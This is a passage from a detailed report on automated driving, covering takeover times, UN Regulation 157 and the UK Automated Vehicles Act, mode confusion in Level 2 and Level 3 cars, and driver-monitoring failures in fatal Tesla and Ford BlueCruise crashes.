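|---|---|---|---|
| All 520 averages: mean 2.72 s, standard deviation 1.45 s | 7.1% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Older drivers who were reading, low urgency: mean 4.33 s, standard deviation 1.84 s | 29% | 8.3% | 1.2% |

The first row is probably too optimistic, because its standard deviation measures how much group averages varied, and individual drivers vary more than that. The second row uses the spread among individual drivers in an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), but those drivers were in no hurry, so some may have been slow by choice.

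Neither row is a sound basis for setting how long a real car should wait. The estimates for the slowest drivers depend heavily on the choice of curve, and no curve fitted to alert volunteers accounts for a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues likewise considered their own data unsuitable for estimating crash risk or setting a safe time budget. The table does show that the mean is a poor guide to how long slower drivers need. A seven-second budget is more than two and a half times the mean takeover time, but on these figures it would still be too short for between 1 in 60 and 1 in 12 drivers.

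### What the experiments leave out

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers can't get hurt in a simulator, so they may react more slowly than they would on a road. Other features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they are. In 92 of the studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people are about a second faster the second time. An owner who gets a takeover request twice a year has no such practice. Drivers who could tell that a request was coming were also about half a second faster, and volunteers in a takeover experiment have good reason to expect one.

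Some people in these experiments never responded, so they have no takeover time and are missing from the averages. Few experimenters recorded how sleepy their participants were. In the handful of comparisons where drivers had their eyes closed before the request, they took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, but resting with closed eyes is not the same as having been asleep for ten minutes.

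Most experiments on takeover time have tested emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers took back control without urgency, as they might before a motorway exit, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. They took substantially longer than drivers in earlier published studies, and longer still after reading.

Takeovers reported from real cars are faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. Data like this normally comes from test programmes, whose drivers are paid to watch the road, so it is weak evidence of how quickly an owner who is reading would take over.

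### What a Level 3 car has to do

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The original rules limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the limit has been 130 km/h since January 2023.

The regulation's term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". For an event the car knows about in advance, such as reaching its exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the demand must come as soon as the car detects it. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds.

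If the driver still has not responded, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. The manoeuvre may start at once if the car or system has a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car that can change lanes by itself must do so if needed to reach the safest available stopping place. Otherwise it stops in its own lane.

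A Level 3 car that held 130 km/h for the full ten seconds and then braked at 4 metres per second squared would travel about 524 metres between the takeover demand and the stop. It would therefore need to detect a situation it cannot handle about that far ahead. At the original limit of 60 km/h, it would need about 200 metres.

During those ten seconds, a Level 3 car under these rules must still respond to an imminent collision by braking, with full force if necessary, or swerving where appropriate. In the typical experiment, by contrast, the car hits the obstacle unless the volunteer acts. If the car works as the regulation requires, it stops when the driver is too slow to take over. The danger is that it may fail to recognise a hazard or stop somewhere unsafe.

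The regulation also requires entertainment on the car's screens to stop as soon as the demand begins. This requirement does not cover the driver's phone, although holding a device was one of the two largest causes of delay in the experiments.

### Who is responsible during the transition

The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses the term "transition period" for the time between the car's demand that a person take over and the moment they must be in control. Ministers must set requirements designed to ensure that this period is long enough, though the Act gives no number of seconds. The requirements must also be designed to ensure that anyone who may legally use the car, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand, and that the car drives safely and legally until the period ends. The car must then alert the person again and deal safely with the situation if they have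 not taken over.

While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". The Act's *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) protects this person from prosecution for how the car drives. The company that sought the car's authorisation, usually its manufacturer or developer, is responsible instead, according to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

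Suppose a car gives its user ten seconds to take back control. If it drifts into another lane six seconds after the demand, the user has committed no driving offence. If the user takes over after eight seconds and immediately hits a barrier because of the position the car was already in, they are still protected, unless their own driving fell below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. After ten seconds the protection ends, even if the user is still looking at a phone. They are then legally the driver, although the law does not treat them as having caused what the car did by itself.

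The user regains the protection if the car does not respond safely when they fail to take over. In court, users have to prove that the system was driving and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue that the car did not respond safely, they only need enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The car's record of when the demand began would be important evidence.

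The words "in the circumstances" could matter a great deal, because a court would have to decide how much allowance to make for erratic steering, which Merat and colleagues found continues for some time after people take over. The rules did not take effect immediately, since the definition of a user-in-charge was not in force at royal assent, according to the notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. They also apply only to authorised self-driving systems, so the driver of a Level 2 car has no transition period.

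### Late warnings and silent failures

Even when a Level 2 car does warn its driver, the warning can come too late to be useful. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 with its driver-assistance system on approached roadworks on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui. It hit a concrete barrier, and three people died. Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 22:44:24 | The car travels at 116 km/h with the system on |
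| 22:44:24 | The system warns of an obstacle and begins to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | The driver has taken over, and is steering and braking |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, having last recorded a speed of about 97 km/h |

By this account the driver took about a second, much less than the average in experiments. At 116 km/h, a car covers 64 to 129 metres in two to four seconds. A driver who reacted in one second and then braked as hard as possible would need about 97 metres to stop, so it is unclear whether anyone could have stopped in time after the warning. An attentive driver might have seen the roadworks earlier, and the system required the driver to watch the road, but a driver could not rely on the warning alone for enough time to stop. The timeline comes from the manufacturer and is accurate only to the second.

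In a silent failure, the driver gets no warning. A car can request a takeover only if it detects that one is needed. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It escalated the investigation in March 2026. The issues include whether the system warns drivers when visibility is too poor for it. The investigation is not a finding that the system is defective.

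In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, the average takeover time was 0.58 seconds longer when the car did not ask the driver to take over. This figure can understate the danger of silent failures because it covers only people who did take over. In the Volvo experiments, where the car headed for an obstacle without warning, 28% of drivers hit it. Takeover time measures how quickly people act once they realise they must, and many may not realise it in a silent failure.

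### When nobody takes over

Stopping is usually safer than driving on with nobody in control, but a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard. In each of two crashes in October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live lane of an American motorway at night, and another vehicle hit it. Both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the regulator.

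The first car stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9.25 pm on 6 October, where a lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry. The second stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am on 31 October, and a Ford pickup hit it from behind. Tesla's reports list both cars' speed as zero and confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged.

It is not publicly known why the cars stopped. In the public versions of its reports to the regulator, Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and the field that would show whether the car was within its operating conditions, saying they were confidential business information. The drivers may have ignored warnings until the cars stopped themselves, in which case the cars needed a safer place to stop. The software may also have braked for something that wasn't there, which would call for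 better software, or the cars may have stopped for some other reason.

The safety of a car that stops in its lane also depends on the drivers behind it. Some of them will be using partial automation themselves, and Ford's cruise control, for example, does not brake for stationary cars at high speed. UN Regulation 157 reduces this risk by requiring the stopping car to use its hazard lights and, if it can change lanes by itself, to move to a safer stopping place where possible. But the regulation still allows a car without that ability to stop in a live lane, even if the manoeuvre begins at 130 km/h. The case for selling Level 3 cars therefore depends partly on how often drivers fail to respond and where their cars then stop.

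## How do drivers lose track of what mode the car is in?

A driver can change a car's mode by nudging the wheel or pressing a pedal, and the only sign may be a small icon on a dashboard they aren't looking at. Some drivers then believe the car is steering or braking when it isn't. Others know which mode is on but misunderstand what they have to do in it. Small road studies have found both problems in drivers' first hour with a car, and clearer displays have only partly prevented them.

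### Mode errors in aircraft

Researchers first studied this problem in airliners. An autopilot can have many modes, and the same input can mean different things in each. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg. In one explanation that French investigators considered likely, the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated "33" as 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. This would be a mode error, an action that suits the mode a person believes is on but not the one that is really on.

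In their 1995 paper *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Nadine Sarter and David Woods used "mode awareness" to mean knowing which automation is active, how it performs and what it leaves for the person to do. By this definition, a pilot who can name the mode may still lack mode awareness.

In a car, the problem takes three forms. Drivers may not know which mode is on, may accidentally switch off the automation or override part of it, or may know the mode but not their duties in it, such as keeping both hands on the wheel. A driver who immediately notices an accidental override isn't confused about the mode. The override becomes dangerous when the driver doesn't notice it and keeps relying on the car.

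### Sixteen drivers and two levels of automation

Drivers of a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 must remember which duties apply at each level. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, studied how 16 people managed this in a modified Volvo XC90 on a public highway in Gothenburg. The Level 2 system was Volvo's own, while a researcher hidden in the back seat simulated Level 3 by driving the car with concealed controls. All the participants regularly used adaptive cruise control, and none worked in the car industry. The researchers explained both systems beforehand, much as a dealer might to a buyer. During a drive of about 45 minutes, participants could use Level 2 whenever they liked and Level 3 when the car offered it, for about eight minutes in each direction.

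Five of the 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, which required hands on, a total of 11 times. In two cases, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, perhaps to test the system. In the other nine, the driver let go completely. Some may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, while others may have misunderstood the instructions or carried over a habit from Level 3. Three drivers held the wheel in Level 3, which is safe but defeats much of the purpose. One of them said, "I am trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems."

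Three drivers accidentally switched Level 2 off with a pedal, six times in total. They eventually noticed it was off but didn't understand why, and some did it again. After the first takeover request, three drivers were unsure which mode they were in. Two of them expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it had gone back to fully manual driving. A driver who expects this could wait for steering help that is no longer available. None of the three was confused after later requests.

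Participants also made 19 attempts to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable. (The paper attributes these to four drivers in its text and to 15 in a table.)

Each participant used two dashboard displays, in random order. One showed only the most essential information for each mode. The other was a redesign with clearer cues about what the system could do and what the driver had to do. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, analysed the same drives and counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight drivers, 10 with the minimal display and 15 with the redesign. The redesign clearly didn't solve the problem, but the counts don't show that it was worse, because a few drivers account for many of the cases.

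Novakazi and colleagues used interviews and the drivers' running commentary to attribute 24 of the 25 cases to a misunderstanding of what each system was for. Many drivers seemed to rely on beliefs about automated cars that they had formed by using cruise control at home or reading about other systems. One said of the automation, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere," although the researchers had explained that Level 3 worked only on certain roads. Another felt "responsible 100% of the time", even in Level 3.

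Two drivers responded to a takeover request by adjusting their grip on the wheel, because they thought they had been holding it wrongly. They should have pressed two buttons to take control. The study design probably contributed to this error. For safety reasons, the researchers had told participants not to end Level 3 by braking or steering, which are the natural ways to take over.

### Drivers who thought the automation was on

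Confusion also occurs in cars with only one automated mode. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, with a safety driver beside them. They found five cases of mode confusion among four drivers. In every case, the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

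One driver tried to switch Autopilot on with the stalk, failed, and let go of the wheel before noticing on the dashboard that it was off. Another wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the main carriageway, and kept both hands near the wheel in case it didn't. A slight touch on the wheel switched Autopilot off, but the driver still didn't take hold of it. When the car stayed on the carriageway, the driver grasped the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it," unaware that nobody had been steering.

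Banks and colleagues also identified a conflict in the driver's job. The car usually shows its mode on the dashboard, so a driver who watches the road as instructed is more likely to miss a mode change.

Drivers can miss a sound that signals the automation has switched off. Wilson and colleagues (2020), in a study that Kim and colleagues discuss, observed 21 people using a Level 2 car on a public highway in normal traffic. Many switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the controls, and some then believed it was still on, even though the car had played a sound. They found out from the car's behaviour, for example when it didn't slow down as they expected. These accidental deactivations happened early in the drives, so practice probably makes them rarer.

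### What such small studies can show

Studies of 12 to 21 people will usually reveal common errors but miss rare ones, which could still cause many crashes across millions of cars. If 10% of drivers would make a certain error on a drive like the one in Gothenburg, the chance of seeing it at least once among 16 drivers is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If only 1% would make it, the chance falls to 15%.

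Small studies also give imprecise estimates of how common an error is. Five drivers out of 16 is 31%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 59%. That range applies only to people in their first hour with an unfamiliar car and a researcher on board. In the Warwickshire experiment, researchers repeatedly prompted people to hand over and resume control, so they had more chances to get confused than on a normal journey.

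Owners report much less trouble. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues asked drivers of Level 2 cars whether they always knew when the automated mode was on, and the average answer was 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. Experience may well explain some of the difference. But drivers can't report mistakes they never noticed, and the driver in Warwickshire who "had a handle on it" would presumably have given a high score too.

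### What one push of a pedal switches off

Level 2 combines adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead, with lane keeping, which steers. When a driver brakes, turns the wheel or accelerates, the car may switch off one function, both or neither. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) asked 838 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, who would be doing each part of the driving after such an intervention. They compared the answers with the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands.

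| Driver's action in Level 2 | Expect the driver to control speed afterwards | Expect the driver to control distance | Expect the driver to steer | What the nine cars do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 87% | 85% | 77% | All stop controlling speed and distance; five also stop steering |
| Turns the wheel | 46% | 47% | 94% | All keep controlling speed and distance; five stop steering |
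| Presses the accelerator | 86% | 73% | 44% | About half keep controlling speed and distance; the rest stop after a long press |

If a driver taps the brake because a lorry has drifted towards their lane, they have to take over control of the speed in all nine cars. In five of them the driver also has to steer, while the other four keep their lane-keeping function on. Nearly a quarter of respondents expected the car to keep steering after they braked, which would be wrong in those five cars. This mistake is particularly dangerous because the driver is relying on steering assistance that is no longer active.

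The opposite mistake can also cause trouble. Almost half of respondents thought they would have to control the speed after turning the wheel, but all nine cars keep controlling it. A driver who steers onto a slip road expecting the car to coast could find it still holding motorway speed. Drivers who change cars also can't rely on what they learned in the last one.

The survey is limited because respondents answered hypothetical questions and only 229 had used both functions. It also asked who was "mainly" steering, and "the driver" can be a reasonable answer even when lane keeping is on, because in many Level 2 cars it only assists. Still, respondents were divided about what the car would do, yet very few chose "I don't know", so most seemed to think they knew.

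Respondents expected a Level 3 car to keep doing more of the driving than a Level 2 car after they intervened. After pressing the brake, 52% thought they would have to steer at Level 3, compared with 77% at Level 2. More than 99% said they would have their hands on the wheel at Level 2 after braking, turning the wheel or accelerating. At Level 3, the figure was 66% after braking, 77% after turning the wheel, 60% after accelerating and 95% after a takeover request. If braking returns a Level 3 car to manual driving, about a third of these people would have their hands off the wheel while nothing was steering the car. Few of them can have used Level 3, which was hardly on sale, so new owners would start with these expectations. The Level 2 answers may not match what people do, since almost a third of the Gothenburg drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2 after researchers had told them not to.

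### Two crashes with the accelerator pressed

Pressing the accelerator can be an especially confusing way to override automation, because it may leave some of the system running. While the pedal is down, the driver controls the speed and cruise control doesn't brake, but the car may keep steering, so it can feel as though the automation is still on.

This was central to the legal dispute over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

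In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding, had looked away from the road and was overriding Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The victims' side argued that Tesla had oversold the system and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake if something was in its way. His testimony and Tesla's account of the override can both be true, since pressing the accelerator may have stopped the car from braking for the obstacle without McGee realising that it would.

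In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% legally responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict isn't a finding that McGee misunderstood the effect of the pedal. The case is now before a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). On these figures, that limit would be about $129 million.

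The second crash happened in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 was on a residential street with a 30 mph limit, which ended at a junction where through traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on and into a house at more than 70 mph, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, Fortune (2026) reported. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy replied on X that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the pedal was still down after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

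The NTSB's preliminary report *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supports parts of both statements. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, and data from the car show that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. In this car, the system could therefore be on without controlling the speed.

Investigators have not established why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake, which also happens in cars with no automation, or he may have wanted to go faster. Neither would mean he misunderstood the mode, so there is no basis yet for calling this crash mode confusion. Police said the driver was not drunk and was cooperating. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reported that they later arrested him on a manslaughter charge. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the road-safety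 regulator has opened its own investigation.

### Displays, modes, rules and practice

Clearer displays are the most common proposal, and they help drivers understand some things. *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding* (Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 dashboard designs on 1,080 people who had used Level 2 automation. Each person answered questions about one design shown on a screen. Changing how the display showed cruise control and lane keeping did not significantly affect whether people understood who was controlling the speed or the steering. A reminder to hold the wheel did help. Without one, 82.5% knew that they had to keep their hands on the wheel, compared with 87.8% of those shown an icon and 94.4% of those shown an icon with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel".

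Respondents had already read in the introduction that they had to keep their hands on the wheel, and none of them was driving, so the percentages may be higher than they would be in real traffic. The comparison between designs is more reliable. It suggests that a display can remind drivers of a simple rule but is less effective at explaining how they and the car share the driving.

Having fewer modes would give drivers less to confuse. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Feldhütter and colleagues, in which people who alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 made more mode errors than people who had only Level 2. Banks and colleagues would remove both levels. They think a person should either drive, with help on speed or steering but not both, or not be needed even as a backup. Manufacturers are unlikely to agree, because they sell so many Level 2 cars. In *Do I have it?* (2026), Mohammad,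 Kim and colleagues consider strict limits on the number of modes impractical because regulations and manufacturers' designs vary so much.

Consistent rules might achieve some of the same benefit without removing anything. In a survey paper, Kim and colleagues propose that a car should always return to manual driving after a takeover request, whatever mode it was in before. This matches what most people expect, as fewer than 10% of respondents thought the car would still be doing any of the driving at that point. The Gothenburg car followed this rule, and the three drivers it confused were confused only once. This is encouraging, but a test of 16 people in one car can't show whether a rule shared by all brands would reduce errors. Such a rule would also have to cover the driver's use of the brake, wheel and accelerator, where people's expectations are more divided. Any rule for the wheel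 would need to allow for cars whose automated steering stays active when the driver helps.

Many owners don't know which driver-assistance functions their car has, and guided first use is meant to address this more basic problem. Mohammad and colleagues surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent models that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these, 17.1% wrongly believed that their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it had no lane keeping. Owners who correctly and confidently said they had a function tended to mention having used it, getting clear feedback from the car or hearing about it from a dealer. The researchers suggest that a salesperson or the car itself could guide new owners through their first use, but they haven't tested this. The survey can't show that it would work, because people who know they have a function are also more likely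 to try it.

Other studies have found that trained drivers make fewer mode errors, so the idea is plausible. A briefing in the car park is probably too little, since the Gothenburg drivers had one. It would be better to have new owners cancel the system with the brake, the wheel and the accelerator in turn, and see what the car stops doing each time.

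## Can driver monitoring keep people attentive?

Driver monitoring can get a driver's hands back on the wheel or eyes back on the road within seconds, but the evidence that it makes people attentive is much weaker. The sensors detect physical signs, such as a slight turn of the wheel or a look through the windscreen, and drivers can learn to produce these without paying attention. Stricter alert rules would close some of the gaps that investigators found after two fatal crashes in 2024.

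### What the sensors measure

A steering-torque sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel. In the hands-required mode of the Ford cars, a warning appears after 15 seconds without any turning force. Turning force is an indirect measure of attention, so a driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road and watches every car ahead may get a warning, while one who nudges the wheel while reading a message does not. In the first fatal partial-automation crash that the NTSB investigated, in Florida in 2016, the car detected turning force for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes that Tesla's Autopilot was on. That record can't show whether the driver's hands were resting on the wheel the rest of the time.

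A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence of attention. Software estimates where the driver's eyes and head are pointing and assigns that direction to a zone. Ford's zones include the windscreen, the instrument display, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells, and the driver counts as attentive only when looking towards the windscreen. After five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

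Neither method measures what the driver understands. A gaze camera would have classed all five drivers who hit the rubbish bag in the first Volvo obstacle test as attentive, because they were looking at the road. The Ford camera also isn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford's separate drowsiness alert relies on irregularities in the driver's steering, so it can't work while the car is steering.

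### San Antonio: four seconds out of five

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, and its driver was following directions to a charging station. According to the NTSB, neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

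Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk. But the hazard was visible. The road was straight and lit, at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and the view extended about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Shortly before, a driver ahead of the Ford had avoided the Honda by changing lanes quickly.

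The Ford's driver was not new to the system. He had bought the car new and it had covered almost 12,000 miles. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, although he might have glanced at the navigation screen. The car's monitoring module had recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Time before impact | Looking at | Duration | Distance covered |
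|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but the system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in that time. It gave an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, and any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore alternate between 4.9 seconds looking away and 0.2 seconds looking at the road, spending 96% of the time looking away without getting an alert.

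Each of his looks at the screen also met the US regulator's guidelines for in-car devices, another common standard. The guidelines allow two seconds and none of his looks lasted more than 1.6, but the pattern of looks was dangerous. A glance of 0.4 seconds can be enough to spot a hazard if the driver is expecting one. But in a laboratory study cited by the NTSB, hazards appeared in only 1% of road scenes, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. At night, in sparse traffic, the driver had little reason to expect a stopped car. He also had to notice that it wasn't moving, which is hard to judge at a distance because the main clue is how fast the car ahead appears to grow.

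The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, likely by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to his overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors. The driver declined an interview through his lawyer, so the finding of overreliance is inferred from the glance record, the earlier alerts and his familiarity with the car. People also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand, but doing so 80% of the time at 75 mph is harder to explain unless he was leaving the driving to the car.

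### Would a stricter rule have warned him?

The driver had received two alerts before those final five seconds, one 29 seconds and the other eight seconds before impact. Each meant that he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds, or possibly eight, depending on the type of alert. The NTSB added these periods to the four seconds in the table and estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

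Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, expects more of a monitoring system. To earn a top rating, a car must warn a driver who has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. By the NTSB's estimate, the driver exceeded that limit by four to ten seconds.

The margin is uncertain. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the look away from the road that triggered it happened before the 30-second period began. The records place only 10 to 13 seconds of looking away inside that period, which is at or just over the limit. They also don't show where he was looking for most of the time between the alerts. If he looked at the road for two seconds at any point, the count would have restarted.

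If he never did, the running total would have reached 10 seconds between 14 and 8 seconds before impact. Euro NCAP also requires an alert after any single look away of three seconds, regardless of what the driver did earlier. That rule would have triggered a warning 10 to 13 seconds before impact, whereas Ford's five-second rule triggered one 8 seconds before.

An earlier warning might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the one he got eight seconds before impact left enough time to stop. The Ford was then about 267 metres away, and a driver who took the average 2.7 seconds to respond and then braked hard would have needed about 160 metres. The Honda's driver apparently looked up, since the alerts did not escalate, but by five seconds before impact he was looking at the screen again. The reset rule may therefore matter more than the threshold. Under Euro NCAP's version, glances of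 0.4 seconds would not have reset the count, and the system could have kept warning him.

Even under the stricter rule, a driver can look away from the road 59% of the time without breaking either limit, by alternating 2.9 seconds away with two seconds back on it.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, but on what?

The second crash happened eight days later, at 3.16 am on 3 March, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was getting out. A 23-year-old woman in another Mach-E, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both men. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered. The car's collision-warning system requested an alert only in the last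 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood test also found the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but could not determine when she had used the drug.

She had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded her eyes as on the road and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from the same camera shows her holding a dark rectangular object, which the NTSB thought was probably a phone. Investigators tested the system in another Mach-E and found that it could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in front of it. They never gained access to her phone, and her records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, so she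 was probably using it, but this has not been proven.

The NTSB attributed the crash to her failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, likely by the phone. It traced the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without its speed-limit system. That system reads road signs, but drivers can set it to cruise up to 20 mph above the limit, so it could have allowed 65 mph even if it had been on. At 45 mph, she would have had the Elantra in view for nearly eight seconds instead of about five, unless other traffic blocked it.

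This crash is weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio, because a drunk driver doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone is dangerous in any car, and nobody knows what she would have done if she had been steering. But it is strong evidence about monitoring, because the system was running normally and recorded no problem with the driver in the final seconds.

A better gaze rule also wouldn't address impaired driving. In 2021, the US Congress ordered a rule, due by November 2024, requiring new cars to have technology against it. The regulator missed the deadline and in early 2026 was still working through more than 18,000 public comments on an early version.

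### What drivers learn from reminders

Two crashes can show how monitoring fails, but not how people usually respond to it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies with MIT that followed volunteers for a month each.

In one of them, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At that time, Autopilot monitored drivers only with a steering-torque sensor. If it detected no force for a short while, it showed a reminder to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

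The volunteers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, including 12 for one driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, but the rate of first reminders rose by 26%. In the ten seconds before and after each reminder, drivers increasingly looked away, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel again sooner after a reminder stopped. They had learned when a reminder would come and what would end it. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that if you train people to think paying attention means nudging the wheel, "then that's exactly what they'll do". A carmaker that looked only at the drop in escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that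 its reminders were working very well.

About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. False alarms like these probably teach people that a reminder means they should nudge the wheel and has little to do with the road.

The study did not measure crashes, and one inattentive person can distort the results of a group of 14. IIHS accepts that the effect on safety is hard to measure, because the odds of a crash rise the longer a driver's attention wanders, but many short lapses in a row can leave too little attention in between to be useful.

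In the other study, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. The researchers split them into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study, once to improve the lane centring and once to change the attention reminders. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. Distraction rose in the second half of the month in the two groups that drove before the new reminders. It did not rise in the group with the new reminders, but those drivers were distracted for more than 30% of their time with the system from the beginning. The researchers had also switched to recruiting people who drove a lot on motorways, so they could not tell whether the reminders had made any difference.

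Both studies suggest that reminders reliably change what people do in the seconds after a reminder. Neither found that people became more attentive overall.

### Does it matter if drivers let go of the wheel?

BlueCruise and similar systems replace the hands-on rule with a camera, and critics worry that drivers who let go of the wheel will also stop thinking about the road. *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), the most extensive test of this, by the German engineering firm fka and two universities, included a road trial around Munich and four simulator studies. Drivers who could let go of the wheel while a camera monitored their gaze watched the road at least as much as drivers of hands-on systems, and took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits.

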